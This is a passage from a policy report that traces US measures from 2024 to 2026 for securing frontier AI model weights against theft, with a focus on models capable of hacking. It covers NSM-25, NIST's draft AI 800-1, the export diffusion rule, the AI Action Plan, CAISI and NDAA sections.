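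The classified annex may also link AI hacking ability to the protection of model weights, since it covers "countering adversary use of AI", which could include a foreign state hacking with a stolen American model. Even if it does, a private company without permission to read the annex could not follow its instructions.

### Who had to act

All the tasks fell on government bodies. These are the ones most relevant to hacking or theft, with due dates worked out from the memorandum's time limits:

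| Task | Responsible body | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend intelligence priorities that help identify foreign threats to American AI | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
| Develop classified tests of hacking ability | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | US AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
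| Issue guidance to developers on managing risks | US AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| List weak points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors could exploit them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with other agencies | 22 April 2025, then ongoing |
| Report test findings to the president | US AI Safety Institute | 21 July 2025, then yearly |
| Consider foreign access to weights when reviewing investments | Committee on Foreign Investment | No date |
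| Publish guidance on known AI security threats, where appropriate | Defense Department, CISA, FBI and NSA | No date |

Every dated task in the table fell due after President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the earliest by only two days.

The memorandum set no security standard for developers. A company could decline the tests, ignore the guidance and leave its weights badly protected without breaching anything in the public text. Unlike the 2023 order, the memorandum did not require developers to describe their defences. Developers were to get warnings and help from agencies that know far more than they do about foreign spies, without having to do anything in return.

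### How experts read the memorandum

*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats protecting AI companies as counterintelligence work. CSIS argued that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models that China could steal cheaply. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the new priority would bring "more resources and more personnel" to the work. CSIS doubted that the industry as a whole was ready for such threats, and noted that criminals stole chip designs and more than 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia in 2022.

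Experts at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, gave a similar explanation. Emelia Probasco wrote that the government saw AI companies as a strategic asset and could lose the technical, economic and military advantage they provide if it didn't protect them. She noted that companies had told officials about related worries that adversaries might target their models and that bad actors might misuse commercial AI tools. The companies thus raised theft and misuse together, although the memorandum handles them in separate sections.

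Colin Shea-Blymyer, also at CSET, doubted that the US AI Safety Institute could do everything the memorandum required of it. The institute had eight tasks due within a year but lacked significant funding and staff. He also found the division of work between the institute and the NSA unclear. That division matters for weight security because a developer might need to know about a hacking result found only in the NSA's classified tests.

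Other reactions concerned different parts of the memorandum. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union thought national security agencies were being "left to police themselves" in their use of AI. The technology trade association ITI welcomed the institute's larger role.

### NIST's draft guidance on theft

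The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had begun writing guidance for developers before the memorandum. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or AI 800-1, came out in July 2024 in response to the 2023 executive order. The draft recommends voluntary practices for preventing deliberate misuse of models, including for cyberattacks.

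One of the draft's seven objectives is to "manage the risks of model theft". NIST's definition of theft covers unauthorised access to weights, code or other information that would substantially help someone recreate a model or its dangerous capabilities. The draft recommends that security increase with the risk of misuse and with how much controlling that risk depends on secrecy. Unlike section 3.2 of NSM-25, this ties the protection of weights to what a thief could do with the model. The draft names hacking as a kind of misuse, which implies that a model's hacking ability is a reason to protect its weights.

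The draft asks developers, before they train a model, to list the people who might misuse it, such as criminals who want to automate cyberattacks, and to estimate its abilities by comparing it with existing models. It then asks them to assess how likely each of these people is to steal the model. For this step, NIST refers developers to RAND's report on securing weights.

Next, the developer combines the estimates of ability and theft and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. If the risk exceeds that level, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. This avoids the delay of waiting for test results. But the developer chooses its own limit, so a reckless company could set one that never required it to stop.

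NIST also recommends limiting the copying of large amounts of data, restricting staff access to weights, and hiring testers to simulate break-ins. It suggests that developers keep a summary of their security measures that they could share with the public or selected outsiders, but it does not require any inspection.

### An explicit link to hacking

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published on 15 January 2025, cites the memorandum's instruction to issue guidance. Its new appendix on cyber misuse links a model's usefulness for hacking to the risk of its theft, a connection NSM-25 does not make. People who want a model for hacking may be "willing and able to use offensive cyber techniques" to get it. NIST therefore advises developers to consider whether their security would keep out the hackers they have identified as likely misusers, potentially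 including those working for states.

This explicitly links hacking ability to protection against theft. The reasoning is also specific to hacking, because a thief needs hacking skills to steal the model and wants the model to improve those same skills. Someone planning a biological attack may have no hacking skills. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST says basic access limits and identity checks can manage many of the risks. It adds that developers "may not need the highest levels of information security" for weights unless they expect sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

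The gain for a state is less obvious, since it already has good hackers. NIST offers a way to estimate it. It considers three ways a model could help: attackers could automate slow work, succeed more often, or include people who previously lacked the skill. If a model took over a task that fills 20 per cent of an attacker's time, the number of attacks possible in the same period would become:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original number

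Even an expert team could therefore carry out 25 per cent more attacks. If the model did half the work, the team could carry out twice as many. NIST warns that the real increase could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less work could attract more attackers.

An invented example shows how this could inform spending on security. Suppose a group of hackers causes $100 million of damage a year, damage rises in proportion to the number of attacks, and the group has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model. With 20 per cent of the work automated, the expected extra damage in a year is:

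0.1 × 0.25 × $100 million = $2.5 million

With half the work automated, the cost to society is $10 million. The same chance of theft is four times as costly when the model is better at hacking, so a developer has good reason to spend more on preventing theft. The calculation covers only one group, and the damage would be greater if the thief passed the weights on to others.

The appendix also recommends that developers of strong hacking models consider giving trusted defenders access first, so they can find and fix flaws. This plan depends on keeping the weights secure in the meantime. NIST cautions that even if the weights are not stolen, organisations can be slow to install fixes, and many old systems no longer receive any.

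### What changed between the drafts

In the second draft, NIST softened the objective on theft and renamed it "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". It advised developers to first assess whether a theft would significantly increase the risk of misuse. NIST kept the advice to adjust or halt development when the risk of theft rises, but dropped the separate practice of comparing the risk with the company's own limit before training a more dangerous model.

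NIST also distinguished unauthorised access, such as a break-in, from unauthorised use by a customer who jailbreaks a model. It suggested that nobody should be able to access the weights alone, and addressed its advice on protecting them to cloud companies as well.

Some of the changes followed industry requests. The AI Alliance, an industry group, had asked NIST to judge models by marginal risk, as NTIA did. The second draft applies only to the additional risk that a model introduces. The AI Alliance later said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The second draft acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with existing science.

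In *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, Chan and Anderljung asked NIST to specify which models count as dual-use foundation models. The second draft still relies on the 2023 definition, which has no measurable threshold for hacking ability, so a developer would have to decide for itself whether its model was dangerous enough for the advice to apply. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy nevertheless praised the draft as structured and pragmatic.

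On the five tests for a concrete demand, the second draft does better than NSM-25. It names weights as something to protect and asks developers to identify likely thieves. It suggests particular measures but leaves their strength to the developer. It provides for testing and records but no official check, and the only consequence is a halt in work that the developer would impose on itself.

### What became of the guidance and the memorandum

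Trump revoked the 2023 executive order five days after NIST published the second draft. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 15 March (NIST, 2025) but appears not to have published a final version. Up to that point, the most explicit official statement linking AI hacking ability to the protection of model weights was in an appendix to draft voluntary guidance.

The institute had at least begun to carry out the memorandum's instruction to guide developers. The White House had completed another task the day Biden signed the memorandum by publishing a framework for national security agencies' own use of AI. According to CSIS's description, the framework covers topics such as banned uses and staff training, but not the security of companies' weights.

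NSM-25 outlasted the 2023 order by more than 16 months. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum "outdated" and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

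## Early 2025: the export rule on model weights

On 15 January 2025, the day NIST published its second draft, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a binding rule that also cites hacking as a reason to protect model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, put the weights of certain closed models under export control. A company would need a government licence or a valid exception to send them abroad. The United States had controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the diffusion rule would have been the first to control exports of model weights.

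### What the rule controlled

The Bureau gave the weights the control number 4E091, which covers closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's 2023 order. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. The control also covers weights produced abroad on chips under American export control.

The rule exempts published weights. The Bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of no open model trained above the threshold. Developers can also train a published model further without making it subject to the rule's controls, provided the extra training uses no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher.

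A second exemption covers any closed model whose developer trained it with fewer operations than it takes to match the best published model, so the limit changes as published models improve. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it is above the original threshold. The Bureau reasoned that nobody has an incentive to divert a model weaker than one they can download.

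The regulation thus adopts one premise of the case for guarding weights, that a thief could not get the same power another way. However, the comparison uses an average of common benchmarks, which measure general ability, so a closed model that was mediocre overall but exceptional at finding software flaws could escape control.

For models still subject to export controls, the rule treated exports differently depending on who would hold the weights and where. The Bureau listed 18 foreign destinations as low-risk: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

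| Headquarters of the recipient and its ultimate parent | Where the weights would be | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed destination | Abroad, except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia | No licence needed if the facility meets the security conditions |
| United States or a listed destination | Macau or an embargoed country | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
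| Anywhere else | Any foreign country | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

### Hacking as a stated reason

The Bureau explicitly cites hacking as a reason to protect model weights, writing that direct access to them may enable malicious actors to "develop AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks". It adds that developers build in safeguards against dangerous tasks, including help with cyber weapons, and that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could permanently use all of the model's capabilities.

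Hacking is only one of the reasons for the control, alongside weapons of mass destruction, military uses, human rights abuses and the American lead in AI. The formal ground for the control is "regional stability". Like the threshold in the 2023 order, the training threshold does not depend on hacking ability.

The evidence on hacking is also thin. The Bureau cites a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support powerful offensive cyber operations, and a consensus among government experts that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities easier. It gives no test results. NIST's draft, which was only advice, argues the link in more detail than the Bureau's legally binding rule.

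### A model in a Norwegian data centre

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to run the model in Norway, in a data centre owned by a Norwegian cloud company, to give European customers faster service.

The laboratory would first check whether the export rule covered the model. It could classify the model itself or ask the Bureau to do so. If no published model was as capable, classification 4E091 would apply.

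The laboratory would then consider whether it needed a copy in Norway. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces, so the laboratory could serve Norwegian customers from American servers without a licence. Copying the weights to Norway would be an export, even if the laboratory still owned them.

Norway is on the list, so the export could go ahead under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The laboratory would have to tell the cloud company the control number and check who owned the company. If the company's ultimate parent were in the United Arab Emirates, the exception would not apply and the Bureau would presume that a licence should be refused.

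The laboratory would also have to make sure the data centre met the security conditions. One passage in the Bureau's explanation describes these conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion, but the exception applies them to controlled weights even in allied countries. The Bureau allowed a year to meet the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies able to move quickly could start using the exceptions at once.

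Under the rule's first conditions, the server area must have no windows, and the site must have either guards patrolling day and night or an intruder-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The data centre must meet FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls the US government applies to commercial cloud services. It must also follow every best practice in the NSA's April 2024 information sheet on deploying AI systems, whose advice had previously been voluntary.

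Further conditions apply to the weights themselves. They must be on devices that no other organisation uses. For every interface through which someone could reach them, directly or indirectly, the operator must work out how much data it needs to send out, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the rate is high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface must be a narrow one built for a defined purpose, such as answering customers' prompts. For a one-terabyte model, that rate is:

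10^12 bytes ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

At four characters per token, this is about 16,000 tokens a second. A popular service could exceed that rate, and the rule would allow this if the interface was suitably narrow and secure. The condition is therefore much more practical for a commercial model than the limit of about 1.6 kilobytes a second that RAND suggests for SL4.

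It is also weaker. The six-month test applies to each interface separately, so an intruder who controlled 50 interfaces, each sending data at just under the permitted rate, could take the whole model in under four days. The rule also omits RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file.

The last group of conditions covers staff. Anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country may not enter the data centre unescorted. People who have worked for companies from those countries need extra vetting, and the operator must run a programme against insider threats.

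An accredited outside assessor must certify every year that the data centre meets the controls the government requires, and the Bureau can see the result. If the Norwegian company did not meet them, the laboratory could not use the exception and would have to apply for a licence. Under the regulation, the Bureau would favour approval for a recipient from a listed country, but it could attach conditions. Sending the weights without a licence or a valid exception would break American export law, which provides for civil fines and, in wilful cases, criminal prosecution.

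These conditions meet the five tests for a concrete demand better than any earlier American document on weights. They identify the asset, describe measures, require an outside check and carry legal consequences. They are weakest on the attacker, because the operator must analyse an adversary's abilities and intentions but the rule does not set the level of attacker that the defences must withstand. FedRAMP High is one part of RAND's SL4, but the rule does not require SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data.

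### Weights that stayed in the United States

The control on weights imposed no security duty on a laboratory that kept every copy on its own servers in California. Thieves would ignore the licence requirement, so the rule could help protect that laboratory's weights from theft only by limiting the number of places where they were stored.

The rule did little to guard against insiders in the United States. American export law can treat giving a foreign national in the country access to controlled technology as an export to that person's own country. The Bureau waived this provision for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed destination, so an American laboratory could give a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff access to controlled weights without a licence. Requiring a licence would have been awkward for an industry that recruits worldwide, but the waiver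 left companies to decide which employees to trust.

Another Biden measure would have covered some weights inside the country. Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, directed the Defense and Energy departments to offer companies federal land for large AI data centres on condition that they met security requirements. These requirements would not have applied to laboratories that built on private land. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 as part of another order meant to speed up data centre permits.

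### Withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the diffusion rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Bureau would not enforce the rule until the replacement was ready.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the European Commission had both criticised the rule when it came out. The list of favoured destinations included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The other 17, including Poland, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could buy, and companies based there could not receive controlled weights under the exception. From the New World, a commentary site, objected that the rule left room for China to become other countries' default supplier, but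 approved of the exemption for open models.

According to the rule's preamble, any copy of the weights abroad adds to the risk of theft, even in an allied country, and a staged release would give officials time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread. The preamble also noted that the controls left most trade in AI alone. In April 2025, *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) defended Biden's approach as more measured than the wider trade blacklisting that some of Trump's allies favoured.

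The objections are much stronger against the chip limits than against the control on weights. A Polish company short of chips could not build a large data centre, but under the control on weights it could still have used the best American models over the internet. The Bureau acknowledged one drawback of the control on weights, which is that American developers may need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. The administration could have dropped the chip limits and kept the control on weights with its security conditions, but it announced the withdrawal of the whole rule.

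### The legal position since then

Commerce made the announcement in a press release, which does not repeal a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the lack of enforcement left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce would have had to submit to Congress.

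In mid-2026, Miller Chevalier (2026) reported that the Bureau had not yet formally repealed the rule but planned to do so by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. In the meantime, the Bureau was unlikely to penalise a laboratory for sending controlled weights to a poorly protected foreign data centre, but the laboratory was relying on a promise that officials could change.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that exporting its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, required a licence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

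The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it novel that this directive treated the model itself as a controlled item and treated giving someone access to it as an export. The diffusion rule had controlled model weights but deliberately left access unrestricted, so that foreign customers could benefit from a model without holding a copy. The directive blocked paying users but did not make the weights harder to steal.

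CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the episode in a long history of officials trying to avoid controlling too little or too much. An article in Lawfare, a law and policy publication, goes further and rejects the idea that the United States can capture most of AI's economic gains by denying its best models to rivals. That objection applies to export controls meant to preserve an economic lead, but it does not answer the argument for keeping a hacking tool from criminals.

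Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The diffusion rule used two such points, the chips needed to train a large model and the closed weights before they left the country. China's draft export controls of October 2026 are similar in some ways. They cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt technology that is already public, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

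A future US export control might select models by their hacking ability instead of the size of their training runs. An executive order of June 2026 introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order rules out mandatory licensing for the release of new models but does not address exports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model a "strong candidate" for export control.

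## Late 2025: the AI Action Plan and voluntary partnership

The Trump administration set out its approach to AI in the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, two months after Commerce announced the withdrawal of the export rule on weights. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and consists mostly of tasks for government agencies. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the plan as a set of nonbinding policy goals, so a developer could ignore it without breaking any rule.

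### Protection from hackers and insiders

The passage on theft is three sentences long and comes under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The White House wrote that keeping the American lead means balancing the spread of advanced AI against national security, and that the government must also deal with security risks to American AI "companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". The one recommendation is that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers so that companies can protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

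The passage does not mention weights. They would count as intellectual property or as part of a system, but so would a chip design or a training method. The threats include outsiders and insiders, but the passage does not distinguish a lone criminal from a foreign intelligence service. A developer would learn from it that the government wants to help, but not what to protect first or how strong the protection should be.

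As in section 3.2 of Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, the reason given is American leadership, not hacking ability.

### Tests for hacking ability

The plan discusses hacking in a different part, on international policy, where the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It told CAISI to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and to recruit leading researchers for the work.

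The plan argues for testing on the grounds that the United States has the best models, so the dangers in them are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This assumes that adversaries will build comparable models themselves. They could get one sooner by stealing the weights, but the passage does not mention theft.

The AI Action Plan also discusses hacking in its section on infrastructure, where it predicts that AI will become more useful for both attack and defence as it gets better at writing software. It proposes stronger defences for power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. These measures would help the possible victims of a stolen model but would not make the model harder to steal.

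None of the three parts cites hacking ability as a reason to protect AI companies from theft. The passages on testing and protection both assign work to CAISI. If its tests showed that a model was unusually good at hacking, its staff could urge the developer to guard the weights more closely, but the plan does not ask them to.

Any such advice would depend on how reliable the tests were. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's proposals on testing but thought the science of measuring AI capabilities was still at a very early stage (LawAI).

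### Secure data centres and open models

The plan is much more specific about the attacker when it discusses data centres for military and intelligence use. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of the attacker at SL5. The defence and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to work with industry to write new technical standards for these sites.

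The plan recommends this protection because the government will probably use AI with some of its most sensitive data. The recommendation does not cover a company's own data centre, where it trains its next model, though a standard written for government sites could still help a company that wanted to build an equally secure one. Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, praised the recommendation for helping to protect military systems from rival states (IAPS).

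The passage on open models does mention weights, as something academic researchers need access to. According to the White House, open models help start-ups, let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and could become global standards. It therefore wanted the government to create a "supportive environment" for them, while letting developers decide whether to release their models.

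NTIA had also supported open models in 2024, but it wanted officials to watch for rising risks and be ready to restrict publication. The plan keeps the testing but does not say what should happen if a model about to become public turns out to be a powerful hacking tool.

### What changed after Biden

The two administrations gave nearly the same reason for protecting AI companies from spies. The plan differs more from the withdrawn export rule. Commerce had given hacking as one reason for that rule, but the plan does not repeat this argument. It treats foreign copying mainly as an economic and strategic problem. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page refers to stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

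The policy instruments changed more. Biden's 2023 order made developers report how they protected their weights, and the export rule would have required licences or yearly outside assessments for weights held abroad. The plan relies on cooperation instead. The White House counted revoking the 2023 order as progress because, in its view, the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan still allows for binding requirements. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that the plan suggests regulators might in time use test results when applying existing law.

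The plan gives tasks to agencies, unlike the 2023 order and the export rule, which placed duties on companies. NSM-25 also gave tasks to agencies and remained in force until June 2026, so for almost a year officials had instructions from both presidents to help AI companies defend themselves. Voluntary testing also continued at the same institute, under a new name.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

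Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, seven weeks before the plan. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

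Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie's reading fits better on hacking, because Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and hacking had already been on the institute's list under Biden.

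The centre also kept the task of writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. This work could include protection from theft, the subject of draft guidance that NIST had left unfinished in early 2025.

CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their agreements on 5 May 2026.

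Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government can test models before and after release, carry out joint research and share information with the companies. Some tests can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public, while NSM-25 had asked for tests of at least two models.

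Developers often give the testers a version with weakened safeguards or none. Testing this version gives a better measure of the danger of theft than testing the public one, because a thief can remove the safeguards too. The test version also needs protection, since an intruder who reached it could use the model without the usual safeguards until someone noticed.

The announcement does not mention the security of weights, CAISI inspections of a company's defences, or any requirement that a company improve those defences if its model does well on hacking tests. The only improvements it mentions are voluntary changes to products.

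CAISI has since become weaker. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more influence and money.

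### What Congress made compulsory

The US Congress went further than the plan in one respect. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, covers the security of the Pentagon's AI in sections 1512 and 1513. Section 6601 instructs the NSA to write guidance against theft by hostile states. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which was still a bill in January 2026, is similar to section 6601 but stronger.

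| Text | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Names weights? | Hacking ability as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Defense Department | Adopt a security policy for its AI and review current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | No | No |
| Section 1513 | Defense Department, then its AI contractors | Write a security framework and put it into contracts | None for the framework, but an update to Congress by 16 June 2026 | Yes | No |
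| Section 6601 | NSA | Write guidance against theft by hostile states | None | No | No |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (bill) | NSA | Write a "playbook" against theft by states and other well-resourced groups | Reports within 90 and 270 days of enactment | Yes | Yes |

Section 1512 covers the department's own use of AI. The policy it requires must address tampering, jailbreaks and "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers. The section might affect contractors, but it gives them no duties.

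Under Section 1513, once the Pentagon has written the framework, it must change its procurement rules to make companies that develop, store or host AI for it follow the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) called this an "important first". The section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with its weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop it.

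If a laboratory sells the Pentagon access to one model while training a better one that it has not offered to anybody, the section would cover only the first model's weights, apparently even when they are on the laboratory's own servers. The second model's weights would not be covered until the Pentagon acquired that model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that the unreleased model may be the one most worth stealing.

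The security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing the technology or tampering with it. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. For these systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's classified and military networks.

This rule would lead to stronger protection for a model that is good at hacking, because its theft would be more dangerous. However, the section never mentions hacking ability. The Pentagon could apply the same rule to a model that is valuable for planning military logistics.

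On the five tests, section 1513 identifies the asset and a strong class of attacker. The measures depend on a framework that the Pentagon does not yet have a deadline for. Congress wanted the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing scheme that requires many defence contractors to get an outside assessment, so the framework could provide a check. A company that failed could lose the chance to win contracts. The requirements may still be mild, because the Pentagon must weigh them against how much they would slow AI development. The update due in June 2026 was for the congressional defence committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

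Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists section 1513 as a success. The section makes the label "voluntary" inaccurate for Pentagon suppliers, at least once the framework is in force. A developer that sells only to businesses and the public still has no duty under this act to protect its weights.

### The playbook that Congress did not pass

Unlike the Action Plan and the defence act, the bill makes hacking ability an explicit reason to protect a model from theft. It would apply to advanced AI with capabilities that the head of the NSA judges "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Its examples include expert-level performance in "cyber offense", alongside weapons expertise, persuasion, the ability to act without supervision and several others. The definition of theft explicitly covers weights, and includes theft by insiders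 and copying a model through its public interface.

The bill would also have the NSA visit developers' sites, interview experts and work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from nation-states. That description fits RAND's work. The agency would have to identify any level of security that companies could not reach without substantial government involvement. Part of the playbook would be public. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version.

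Even this bill would not require developers to do anything. It provides for advice, and expressly rules out treating the work on government involvement as permission to regulate. Section 1513 makes a stronger demand, but it lacks this bill's explicit link to hacking.

Section 6601 leaves out the bill's list of dangerous capabilities, its mention of weights and its deadlines. It also narrows the theft it covers to theft by states, but adds sabotage. Cooperation with companies is voluntary, and the NSA decides who receives the guidance. If Congress had kept the bill's timetable in the defence act, the final report would have been due on 14 September 2026.

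The NSA appears not to have published any guidance under section 6601. It may have shared some in classified form, as the section allows. The closest public document is the September 2026 advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The advisory's advice on spotting such customers does not help a company protect its weights from intruders.

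### Is partnership enough?

Supporters of partnership argue that each side has information the other lacks. The NSA can watch foreign spies preparing an attack, while a company knows where its weights are and which employees need them. In December 2026 the agency said it was working with AI laboratories because foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" them, according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. A warning about a particular operation could be more useful to a company than a general rule about passwords. The warning can also stay secret, whereas thieves can learn from a published rule what defences to expect.

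Voluntary partnership also adapts faster than binding rules. NIST said the CAISI agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, argued that working with industry helped the centre to expand "at a critical moment". By contrast, contractors cannot follow the requirements of Section 1513 until the Pentagon has written them. Binding rules may also lock in measures that attackers have learned to defeat.

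The case against rests partly on the incentive problem that Nevo raised in his essay on SL5, that a developer would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a security upgrade costs $100 million and reduces the chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. A theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business, and the thief would use the model to do $2 billion of damage to other organisations. The upgrade is then worth:

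to the company: 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million

to everyone: 0.1 × $2.5 billion = $250 million

The company would not choose to buy the upgrade, although society would gain from it. Intelligence about the threat can sometimes change that decision. If the NSA revealed that the real chance of theft was 60 per cent, and the upgrade would halve it, the upgrade would cut the company's expected loss by 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, and would pay for itself. Partnership can therefore work when a company underestimates the threat. It works less well when the company understands the threat but others would bear most of the damage, unless the government pays part of the cost.

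Hacking ability makes this problem worse. If hackers could do twice as much damage with the model, the upgrade would be worth $450 million to everyone but still only $50 million to the company. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation might make the company bear some of the extra cost, but only if victims learned that the attacker had used a stolen model and whose it was.

The other objection concerns verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or assessors they choose. It calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its argument concerns AI safety in general, but the problem is at least as serious for weight security. Outsiders can try to make a public model misbehave, but they need access from the company to find out whether an employee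 could copy its weights.

A partnership could include inspections. The NSA or CAISI could stage mock attacks on companies that agreed to them and report the results to each company or to Congress. But developers with poor defences would have the most reason to refuse, so a voluntary scheme might miss the companies that most needed it. Mandatory inspections would solve that problem without the government dictating every security measure, and officials could still consult the companies when designing them, as section 1513 requires the Pentagon to do with its framework.

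## 2024–2026: British threat assessments and guidance

Most frontier developers are American, and the British government has written more about the harm their models could do to British organisations than about how the developers store their weights. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do most of this work. The NCSC forecasts how attackers will use AI, and AISI tests the models.

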